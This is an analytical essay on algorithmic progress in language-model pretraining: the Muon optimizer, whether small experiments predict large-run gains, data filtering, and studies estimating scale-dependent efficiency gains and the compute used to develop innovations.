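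Suppose M has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which give it a strength of 4 in one direction and 2 in the other. If these entries were the first gradients of a run, Adam would turn each of them into 1, leaving a strength of 2 in the stronger direction and 0 in the weaker one. Muon would produce the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a strength of 1 in both directions.

Calculating the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it. It scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies this formula five times:

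X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

In the example, the strengths start at 0.89 and 0.45 and end at 0.69 and 1.11. More passes approximate UVᵀ more closely, but *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with ten passes were no better than models trained with five.

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the contest back to early 2024, when Andrej Karpathy's code took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s to bring a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28. Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35. Contestants had cut the time to three minutes by January 2025, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds. If the GPUs ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the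 original run used about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. The latest run would take about 11 minutes on a single H100. Faster code also shortens these times, so they don't translate directly into compute-equivalent gains.

The contest's comparisons are unusually reliable because every new entry has to beat a baseline that rivals have already tuned. varunneal, who writes about the contest, quotes Keller Jordan as saying of optimizer research, "I only trust speedruns." But every run trains the same small model, so the contest can't show whether a gain holds at larger sizes.

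### From 124 million parameters to a trillion

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that Muon's advantage shrank when they trained larger models on more text. Some weights kept growing until they exceeded the range that the chip's 16-bit number format represents precisely. The original Muon had no weight decay, and adding it fixed the problem. Training a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens was enough to show this. Plain Muon learned faster at the start, but the version with weight decay finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW. Each run would take about two weeks on one H100.

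The other problem could be found by calculation. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical size of an entry in the update matrix UVᵀ is 1/√max(A, B). This is 0.031 when the longer side is 1,024 and 0.011 when it is 8,192, while AdamW's typical update is 0.2 to 0.4 regardless of shape. A learning rate that suits a small model is therefore too low for a large one. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which also let them reuse settings tuned for AdamW.

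With both corrections, they trained five sizes of model from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52 per cent as much compute as AdamW, a gain of 1.9x. The fitted curves were

Muon: L = 2.506 × C^−0.052

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^−0.054

AdamW has the slightly larger exponent. If the rounded figures are reliable, the gain falls by about 8 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute.

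The larger test was Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion total parameters. Liu and colleagues also trained the same model with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Moonlight was clearly better at programming (37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval) and mathematics (19.8 against 16.1 on MATH). It scored about the same on MMLU and slightly worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

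Moonshot then used a variant called MuonClip for Kimi K2, its 2025 model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot reports training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 300,000 times the compute of the original speedrun. A new problem had appeared in a mid-sized test, where Moonshot's technical report says attention scores grew out of control. MuonClip shrinks the query and key weights when the scores pass a threshold. The chipmaker NVIDIA names GLM-5 as another large model trained with Muon. In NVIDIA's speed tests, Muon's extra arithmetic reduced training speed by 2 to 4 per cent.

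The method could therefore be found with less than 10^19 FLOP per run, but the speedrun version would have been a poor choice for a large model. Moonshot's researchers corrected its faults in stages and needed larger runs to find some of them.

### A better-tuned rival

A measured gain of 1.9x over AdamW is reliable only if AdamW was well tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. They then fitted formulas to the best settings and used the formulas to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

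The speed-up is the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. For Muon and its closest rivals, the speed-up was up to 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters, about 1.3x at 0.3 to 0.5 billion, and 1.1x at 1.2 billion. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest Muon model averaged 67.0 and the AdamW model 67.2. Extrapolating from these runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Chinchilla amount of text.

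Part of the disagreement with Moonshot may come from the learning rate. For models of about half a billion parameters, Liu and colleagues used roughly 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. Other differences in set-up mean the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Moonshot's AdamW baseline could have been better. Wen and colleagues also object to comparing optimizers mid-training, because their loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls. Moonlight and its twin were compared mid-training.

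The predicted reversal has not appeared in later tests. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion total parameters, at up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both models. But this result doesn't directly contradict Wen and colleagues' forecast, which was for 20 tokens per parameter. These models trained on 125 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's advantage grows with the amount of text.

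Muon's main advantage in large runs may be that it learns efficiently from very large batches of text, which small tests rarely measure. Developers with many chips want large batches so that all the chips can work at once. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon keeps learning efficiently at batch sizes where AdamW starts to learn less from the same amount of text, and the 2026 study found that only Muon continued to improve as batches grew.

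Small batches can hide this benefit. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which tested models with up to 720 million parameters, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference between that ranking and their own results to batch size. The benchmark's most carefully tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, which suits a handful of GPUs, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. A laboratory with eight GPUs could therefore have tested Muon competently and still rejected it because the batches were too small.

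Nobody has settled whether Muon's gain grows or shrinks with scale. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives a steeper scaling exponent for Muon in a simplified mathematical model and reports supporting evidence from training language models. A steeper exponent would make the gain grow with scale, but Moonshot's fits and Wen's measurements both suggest that it shrinks as models get larger.

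### False wins and missed wins

A small test can go wrong in two ways. In a false win, the new method looks better but brings no benefit in the large run. In a missed win, the new method looks useless but would have helped. Gains that shrink with scale produce false wins and gains that grow with scale produce missed ones, but either can also happen when scale has no effect at all, because of poor tuning:

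measured gain = true gain × (waste in the old method's runs / waste in the new method's runs)

Waste is the factor by which bad settings increase the compute a method needs. It equals 1 for a perfectly tuned method.

| | True gain | Waste, old method | Waste, new method | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False win | 1.0x | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0x |
| Exaggerated win | 1.1x | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2x |
| Missed win | 1.3x | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.87x |

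A poorly tuned baseline can realistically make a new optimizer look twice as fast as it is. Many optimizer papers copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Papers on at least seven new optimizers had reported a 2x speed-up. An inventor could measure the same speed-up for an optimizer no better than AdamW by tuning it well and running AdamW with the old recipe. Soap's inventors tuned AdamW separately and claimed a 1.4x speed-up, which was closer to what Wen and colleagues measured than any of the 2x claims.

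Giving both optimizers the same settings is also unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Even a carefully tuned comparison can mislead if the experiment has another flaw. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate for AdamW look much lower than it is with proper shuffling. Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models with under half a billion parameters.

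False wins also accumulate when most ideas don't work. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes, of which 10 would help in a large run, and the small test is right 80 per cent of the time. Then 8 of the useful changes and 18 of the 90 useless ones would pass, so more than two-thirds of the changes that passed would be false wins. A second, independent and equally accurate test of those 26 would leave about 6 useful changes and 4 useless ones. Laboratories therefore have good reason to repeat tests at larger sizes even if small experiments are usually right. A second test that reused a badly tuned baseline would not be independent, and many of the same useless changes would pass again.

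### Architecture changes that did not carry over

Researchers have proposed hundreds of modifications to the transformer, and few have lasted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues at Google implemented several dozen in one codebase and tested them on the same tasks, mostly with models about the size of T5-Base. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were generally either minor changes or ones developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues mostly did not tune settings separately for each modification, so they may have missed some real improvements as well as exposing false ones.

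Narang's study mainly tested whether gains persisted when the code and task changed, while *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) tested whether they persisted when the model's size changed. Tay and colleagues trained ten kinds of network, including the standard transformer, over a wide range of sizes and found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another. The standard transformer did not always perform best at a given budget, but it improved most consistently with scale.

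Some of the changes that held up are now standard. Narang and colleagues found benefits from gated feed-forward layers and from RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. OLMo-2, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, uses both. Some more radical designs have also spread. The smaller of the two models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* is a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers. The same study found that Mamba's small convolution weights trained better with AdamW than with Muon. So a change can also fail to carry over because the rest of the model is different, regardless of size.

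### Recipes and datasets since 2019

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that compares progress in training recipes with progress in training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe, which covers the architecture, optimizer and settings, and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a much larger web crawl. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100.

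Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so models were compared by their average score on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests of knowledge and common sense. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x, and switching recipes gave a gain of 3.7x.

Multiplying these numbers would give 44x, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If the 15x gain also applies at 10^19 FLOP, the new dataset lets the old recipe match the 2019 baseline with about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and adding the new recipe lowers this only to about 7 × 10^17. The recipe may help less at such low compute. Patel and Han also report that the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores, and they conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. But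 this finding is about test scores at a fixed budget, so it doesn't show that the savings in compute multiply.

They acknowledge other limits. They tuned little besides the learning rate, so the recipe gains are less certain than the error bars suggest. Some changes in the recipes, such as OLMo-2's extra normalisation, may help mainly in larger models, where training is more likely to become unstable. The figure for data also depends on the choice of test, and would have been different with a test of programming. The Pile, a 2020 dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests little of what models learn from those texts.

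Patel and Han also suspect that clean data matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. But the size of the dataset matters more. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP needs about 580 billion, so it would have to train on OpenWebText 64 times over. The part of the 12.0x gain that comes from cleaner data should therefore shrink with compute, while the part that comes from a larger dataset should grow. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't show which effect would be larger.

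### Choosing between datasets with small models

A developer usually has a narrower question, such as which of two modern datasets will produce the better large model. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often experiments with small models give the right answer. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with 100 tokens per parameter. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

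Tests on models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Each small run takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the compute for the large model. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so relying on the small models would mean ranking about 60 pairs wrongly. Many of those mistakes probably matter little, since datasets of nearly equal quality are the hardest to rank. Repeating a 1-billion-parameter run with a different random starting point could itself change the accuracy on some tests by around two percentage points.

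Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of fitting a scaling law to several sizes and extrapolating, and none did better than using a single size with the same compute. They saw many curves cross, which a single size cannot reveal, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Extrapolation also magnifies noise, which may be why it brought no net benefit over this range.

A better measurement helped more. A small model gets most hard questions wrong, so its accuracy is a poor guide to its training data. The probability it gives to the correct answer is a better guide because it can rise long before the model starts to answer correctly. With this measure, runs using 0.01 per cent of the large model's compute predicted more than 80 per cent of the choices on five tests, including two of programming. One such run would take an H100 about three minutes. The change did not help with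 mathematics, where the small models' choices stayed close to chance.

These results cover about a sevenfold increase in model size, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. The largest known training runs use several hundred thousand times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter models in *DataDecide*. The whole *DataDecide* project took about 820,000 H100-hours, so extending the check to much larger models would be extremely expensive.

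### When filtering stops helping

The best data filter is known to change with compute. A strict filter keeps only the best pages, but a large model may run out of them and have to train on the same text repeatedly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to a set of tests and fits a formula for the share worth keeping. The table applies the formula's exponents to two collections of web text.

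| Compute (FLOP) | Best share to keep, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Best share to keep, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3% | 3% |
| 10^21 | 5% | 9% |
| 10^23 | 10% | 30% |

At 10^19 FLOP, the same filter works best for both collections. A developer who tested only at this scale and kept the top 3 per cent would discard most of the text that a larger model could use. Runs at several scales would show how the best filter changes with compute.

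*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that filtering the data down to about a tenth helped at first for models trained on images and captions. But by the time a model had seen each example that the filter kept about 32 times, training on all the data worked better.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same with language models. Training on the whole web many times over would take too much compute, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To this sample they applied five filters that kept between 2.1 and 50 per cent of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes and measured loss on three collections of text.

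As compute increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst choice to the best. It never caught up with four of the five filtered versions in models with 15 million parameters, but it eventually beat all five in models with 330 million or more. Even adding documents with their words in random order lowered the final loss of the 330-million-parameter model in most cases, perhaps because a shuffled sentence still shows which words appear together.

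Mohri and colleagues then enlarged the sample. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed text passed through the RefinedWeb filter after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Increasing the sample 15-fold raised the compute needed about 150-fold. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the estimated compute of Grok 4. Until then, they expect filtering to remain useful, although the best filter may become looser.

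The estimate extrapolates to a sample 24,000 times larger, and the experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models or synthetic text, either of which could move the crossing point. The direction of the change is therefore better supported than the number. An ordinary small test would miss the change, because a model with 150 million parameters trains on about 15 billion tokens in a *DataDecide* run and would rarely exhaust a modern dataset. Mohri and colleagues shrank the supply of text along with the model, which reproduced a shortage that would otherwise appear only in very large runs.

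## How much of past progress depended on scale, and how much compute its inventors used

Three studies that each cover many advances appear to disagree because they weigh the advances differently. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past compute savings to two changes whose gains grow with compute, and Sanderson and colleagues also conclude that the largest gains depend on scale. Both studies weigh advances by how much compute they save. Barnett, who counts each advance once, found that research teams developed about half of the innovations in two leading open models with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

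### The 22,000x estimate

Most estimates of total progress come from published results rather than controlled experiments. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that the training compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year. But these estimates depend on limited observational data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

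The estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Its researchers collected the test results of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training text by fixed factors:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the time in years, and a and b are the rates of progress in using parameters and text. According to the fitted formula, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A similar estimate, pooled from ten versions of the formula, amounts to a reduction of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months would give about 190x, and halving every 4.5 months would give about 17 million x.

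The researchers call the 22,000x a naive extrapolation. No two models in their data differ in efficiency by as much as 10,000x, and they warn that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models. In their formula, each year's progress is worth the same at every scale. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted unseen results almost as well, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether the gains depended on scale.

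Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, perhaps in small experiments. If developers with better methods also use more text, the formula attributes some of the methods' benefit to the text and underestimates progress. If they use less text because they need less, it overestimates progress.

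In Whitfill's simplified version, which considers only training text, the rate of progress is β_year / β, where β_year is how fast loss falls over time with the same amount of text and β is how fast it falls with more text. Controlled experiments put β at around 0.37, while the observational study found about 0.04. Using the observational value makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times too large.

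Gundlach and colleagues describe this correction as reducing estimated progress by about a factor of ten, but Whitfill's factor applies to the annual rate of growth, which would make the reduction much larger. If the whole rate were nine times lower, the 22,000x gain would shrink to its ninth root, about 3x. That is less than the 7.9x that Gundlach and colleagues measured between a small LSTM and a small modern transformer, so the full correction is hard to believe.

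Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The paper behind the 22,000x figure attributes the difference to the sizes of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year. The formula returned 16.5 per cent when developers with better methods tended to use more text (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 per cent when they tended to use less (−0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, and nobody knows which correlation is closer to the truth. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the compute themselves.

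### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments. All the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9x, measured at a loss that a small transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. Multiplying this by rough figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts models (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x) gives about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

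They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. Their total of 3,360x has three parts:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm of gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms. A tenfold saving then counts the same whether it comes first or last. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total. The 2.6x in the last row is mostly the assumed 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models. If that gain also grows with compute, as some studies suggest, the scale-dependent share rises to about 97 per cent.

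Gundlach and colleagues define a gain by starting from the old method's compute budget, but the 3,360x figure appears to start from the new method's. Their fitted curves give the 2017-style transformer a gain of about 1,400x if it has a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That gain is close to 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300x. If the LSTM has that budget instead, the gain is about 230x, and the total falls from 3,360x to roughly 600x.

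The LSTM in the first comparison would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly as much as GPT-4's estimated training compute, and more than 100 million times as much as the largest LSTM in the experiment used.

Small errors in slope can greatly change the estimated gain over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, then raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25 per cent. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Changing the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed gave a range of 17x to 2.16 million x, but those lines no longer fit the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The assumption about the irreducible loss had much less effect.

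A 6.5x gap remains between 3,360x and 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. The size of the gap also depends on the dates, because the 3,360x covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, about 2.1x a year, while the 22,000x covers only 2014 to 2023. At the 2.83x a year that Gundlach and colleagues quote for the earlier study, eleven years would give about 93,000x and a gap of 28x. Both totals are too uncertain for either gap to mean much.

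Even if their totals are similar, the two studies may disagree about where the progress came from. Gundlach and colleagues credit *Algorithmic progress in language models* with a 60x gain for the transformer, but that number seems to be a translation result that the paper cites from other researchers. The paper's own fitted gain is 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2x to 28x), while Gundlach's curves give a gain in the hundreds at a similar scale. If the transformer's advantage grows quickly with scale, a statistical model that makes it nearly constant would miss that growth. Extrapolating from a single-layer LSTM could greatly exaggerate the growth, as the results for deeper LSTMs in *ParaRNN* suggest.

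### Gains that overlap

Adding up progress by testing one change at a time assumes that separate gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. Replacing one modern component at a time with an older one gave these gains for the modern versions:

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
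| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm after each layer | 1.87x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | less than 1.05x |

The gain predicted from these tests was 3.55x for all the changes since 2017 together, but the fitted curves for the complete old and new transformers differed by only 1.33x. With the switch from the LSTM included, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

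They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might work worse there than in its original car, because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing modern components one at a time can exaggerate their value in the same way.

The shortfall is smaller when measured from the individual training curves, which gave a combined gain of 2.7x, than from the fits, which gave 1.33x. The separate gains overstate the combined gain by a factor of 1.3 using the curves and 2.7 using the fits.

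Other experiments found some overlap. Sanderson and colleagues tested three changes separately and together. In their smaller model, the separate gains multiply to 3.65x, but the three changes together gave 3.48x. In the larger model, the figures were 1.92x and 1.80x. The gains from Patel and Han's new datasets and training recipes overlapped much more. The amount of overlap evidently depends on which changes are combined, so multiplying separate gains can overstate the total slightly or severely.

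### The baseline determines the rate

A gain that grows with scale also makes it hard to say how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who keep using the same mixture-of-experts transformer but increase its training compute 4.1x a year, the historical trend for notable models. The gain over an LSTM then rises by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, while the gain over a dense transformer stays at the assumed 2x.

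Applying these rates to the 3,360x total gives the following illustration:

| Years after 2023 | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,400x | 2x |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 5,500x | 2x |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 8,900x | 2x |
| 3 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 14,600x | 2x |

Nobody invents anything in this example, yet progress is rapid and exponential when measured against the LSTM. It is zero when measured against the dense transformer, so a developer who already uses transformers benefits only from the extra compute, even as the number in the third column grows.

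Estimates based on published models have the same problem, because training compute has grown over time. A formula that attributes gains to the calendar year may be measuring the effect of larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues think this could explain much of the apparent regularity of algorithmic progress.

Estimates of the pace of progress depend on the target level of performance as well as the baseline. An old method may need enormous amounts of compute to match today's best results, but much less to reach an easier target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which covers image recognition, finds that the choice of target can change the estimated pace about tenfold.

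Algorithmic progress has been much slower at small compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, less than the roughly 32x that Moore's law would deliver over ten years. A laboratory that trains only small models has therefore benefited far less from new methods than one that trains large models, and this would be true even if it had invented all of those methods itself.

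### Two small models and a survey of papers

Josephson's essay describes tests on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, and reports a combined gain of about 3.5x from changes that worked at small scale. The current paper by Sanderson and colleagues instead describes tests on two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each needed to match the baseline's final loss.

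Layer normalisation does the same job as RMSNorm, and sparse attention lets each token consult only some of the earlier tokens.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

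The 3.5x gain comes from the smaller model, and it roughly halved when the model doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues classify all three changes as compute-independent because each helped in both models. Under Gundlach's definition, the gains would be scale-dependent because they shrank in the larger model. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a 3.5x gain in a large model.

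The result for sparse attention has the same problem as the result for multi-query attention. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lowest loss of 3.418, clearly better than the baseline's 3.542, yet its reported gain is below 1x. If the losses are right, sparse attention harmed the small model and helped the larger one, so a laboratory that tested only the small model would have rejected it.

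Sanderson and colleagues classified the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent based on published papers. They did not test the transformer against an older network, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models at all. Their estimate of 20x to 50x for the transformer compares it with ensembles of convolutional models from the original translation paper. Against the best single convolutional model on German translation, the base transformer scored higher with about a third of the compute. The gain is therefore at least 3x, but the paper's results aren't enough to determine its exact size.

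Sanderson and colleagues' upper estimate for mixture-of-experts models, 11x, comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million. They acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways. Their lower estimate, 7x, is the headline speed-up from *Switch Transformers*. That speed-up fell to 2.5x against a larger dense model.

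Josephson explains that, when classifying advances from papers, the team also took a method's appearance in only the largest models as a sign that it depended on compute. But developers may use a method only in large models because it saves memory or money there, even if a small test could have shown its value. Multi-query attention is an example, since Shazeer calculated its main benefit before training anything.

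Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. Multiplying the published estimates for the transformer, sparse attention and mixture-of-experts models gives about 670x to 3,900x, compared with 2.8x for layer normalisation and rotary encoding. Comparing these multipliers directly gives the 99 per cent share. On a logarithmic scale, the compute-dependent share is 86 to 89 per cent, close to Gundlach's 88 per cent. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two lists contain different advances and differ on whether the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows.

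### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett studied how much compute researchers used to develop innovations, but not how much compute each one saved. His totals cover 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

| Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Number of innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | ZeRO, several ways of splitting models across chips |
| 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 | 12 | transformer, rotary encoding, FlashAttention |
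| 3 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^21 | 3 | removal of duplicate text, penalty-free load balancing |
| 10^22 to 4 × 10^23 | 12 | Chinchilla scaling law, DeepSeekMoE |

A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them. Barnett concludes that a limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half, and that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

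The result for eight H100s is less certain. His table gives the hardware for only 23 of the innovations, and 14 of those used no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Ten of the 13 without a hardware figure used at least 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s would need more than a month for 10^22 FLOP and about a year for 10^23, so most of these ten teams probably had more chips, which would put the share within the eight-H100 limit closer to 40 per cent. But some teams could have managed with fewer chips by running them for longer.

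Papers also leave out failed experiments. If every team had used ten times as much compute as it reported, the number of innovations that took no more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP would fall from 21 to 15. Barnett's totals exclude the earlier research each paper built on, and many exclude later tests in larger models.

Total compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that used a measurable amount. The speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

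This growth could mean that the easy ideas are running out or only that researchers now have more chips, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell which. But the compute used in experiments has grown by 2.5x a year and that of notable training runs by 4.1x, so experiments shrink by nearly 40 per cent a year relative to those runs. If Barnett's trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP, and a compute limit that was harmless in the past could then slow research. Even so, 10^24 FLOP is well below the compute used to train the largest models of 2025.

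The list covers only pretraining methods that developers adopted and described publicly. It leaves out RLHF, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek also had reason to cite its own work, which accounts for 5 of the 17 innovations listed for V3.

### Counting ideas and weighing them

Barnett's count weights the transformer the same as a minor improvement in splitting a model across chips. His conclusion becomes stronger if larger gains count for more. Gundlach's decomposition attributes 72 per cent of the logarithmic gain to the transformer, and the experiments in its original paper took about 10^20 FLOP or less. The Chinchilla scaling law accounts for another 16 per cent. Its inventors used far more compute than GPT-2's training took, but Porian and colleagues later corrected Kaplan's rule with about 4 × 10^20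 FLOP.

A compute limit at GPT-2's level would therefore have allowed the published research behind at least 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain, and perhaps nearly all of it. But people with large computers still get most of the benefit. By the same calculation, the methods of 2023 reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20 at 10^16 FLOP, and by a factor of hundreds or thousands at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A limit on training runs would deny developers most of that saving even if they knew every method.

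These weights are as uncertain as the extrapolation behind them. If the transformer's gain over a well-designed recurrent network is closer to 3x than to 1,000x, the transformer accounts for less of past progress and other advances, such as better data, account for more. Many of those advances also produced visible gains in small experiments, so this would change the ranking of the advances more than the conclusion about whether small experiments could have found them.

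All three studies also examine only methods that somebody found and other people adopted. A method that researchers discarded after a disappointing small test, and that nobody tried in a large model, appears in none of the lists. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. Sparse attention may have behaved this way in Sanderson's tests, though someone found it anyway. We can't tell from the historical record how many other such methods researchers missed.

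The next table compares the main cases. The second column lists what the inventors or early developers reported, and the third gives the smallest experiment that showed a benefit, even if other people ran it years later.

| Advance | Compute the inventors used (FLOP) | Smallest scale at which the gain was visible (FLOP) | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^18 in 2017; about 10^15 in later tests | Yes, against the older LSTM |
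| Chinchilla scaling law | 10^23 | 10^21 per model in 2022; about 10^17 in total in a later test | Yes, above about 10^19 |
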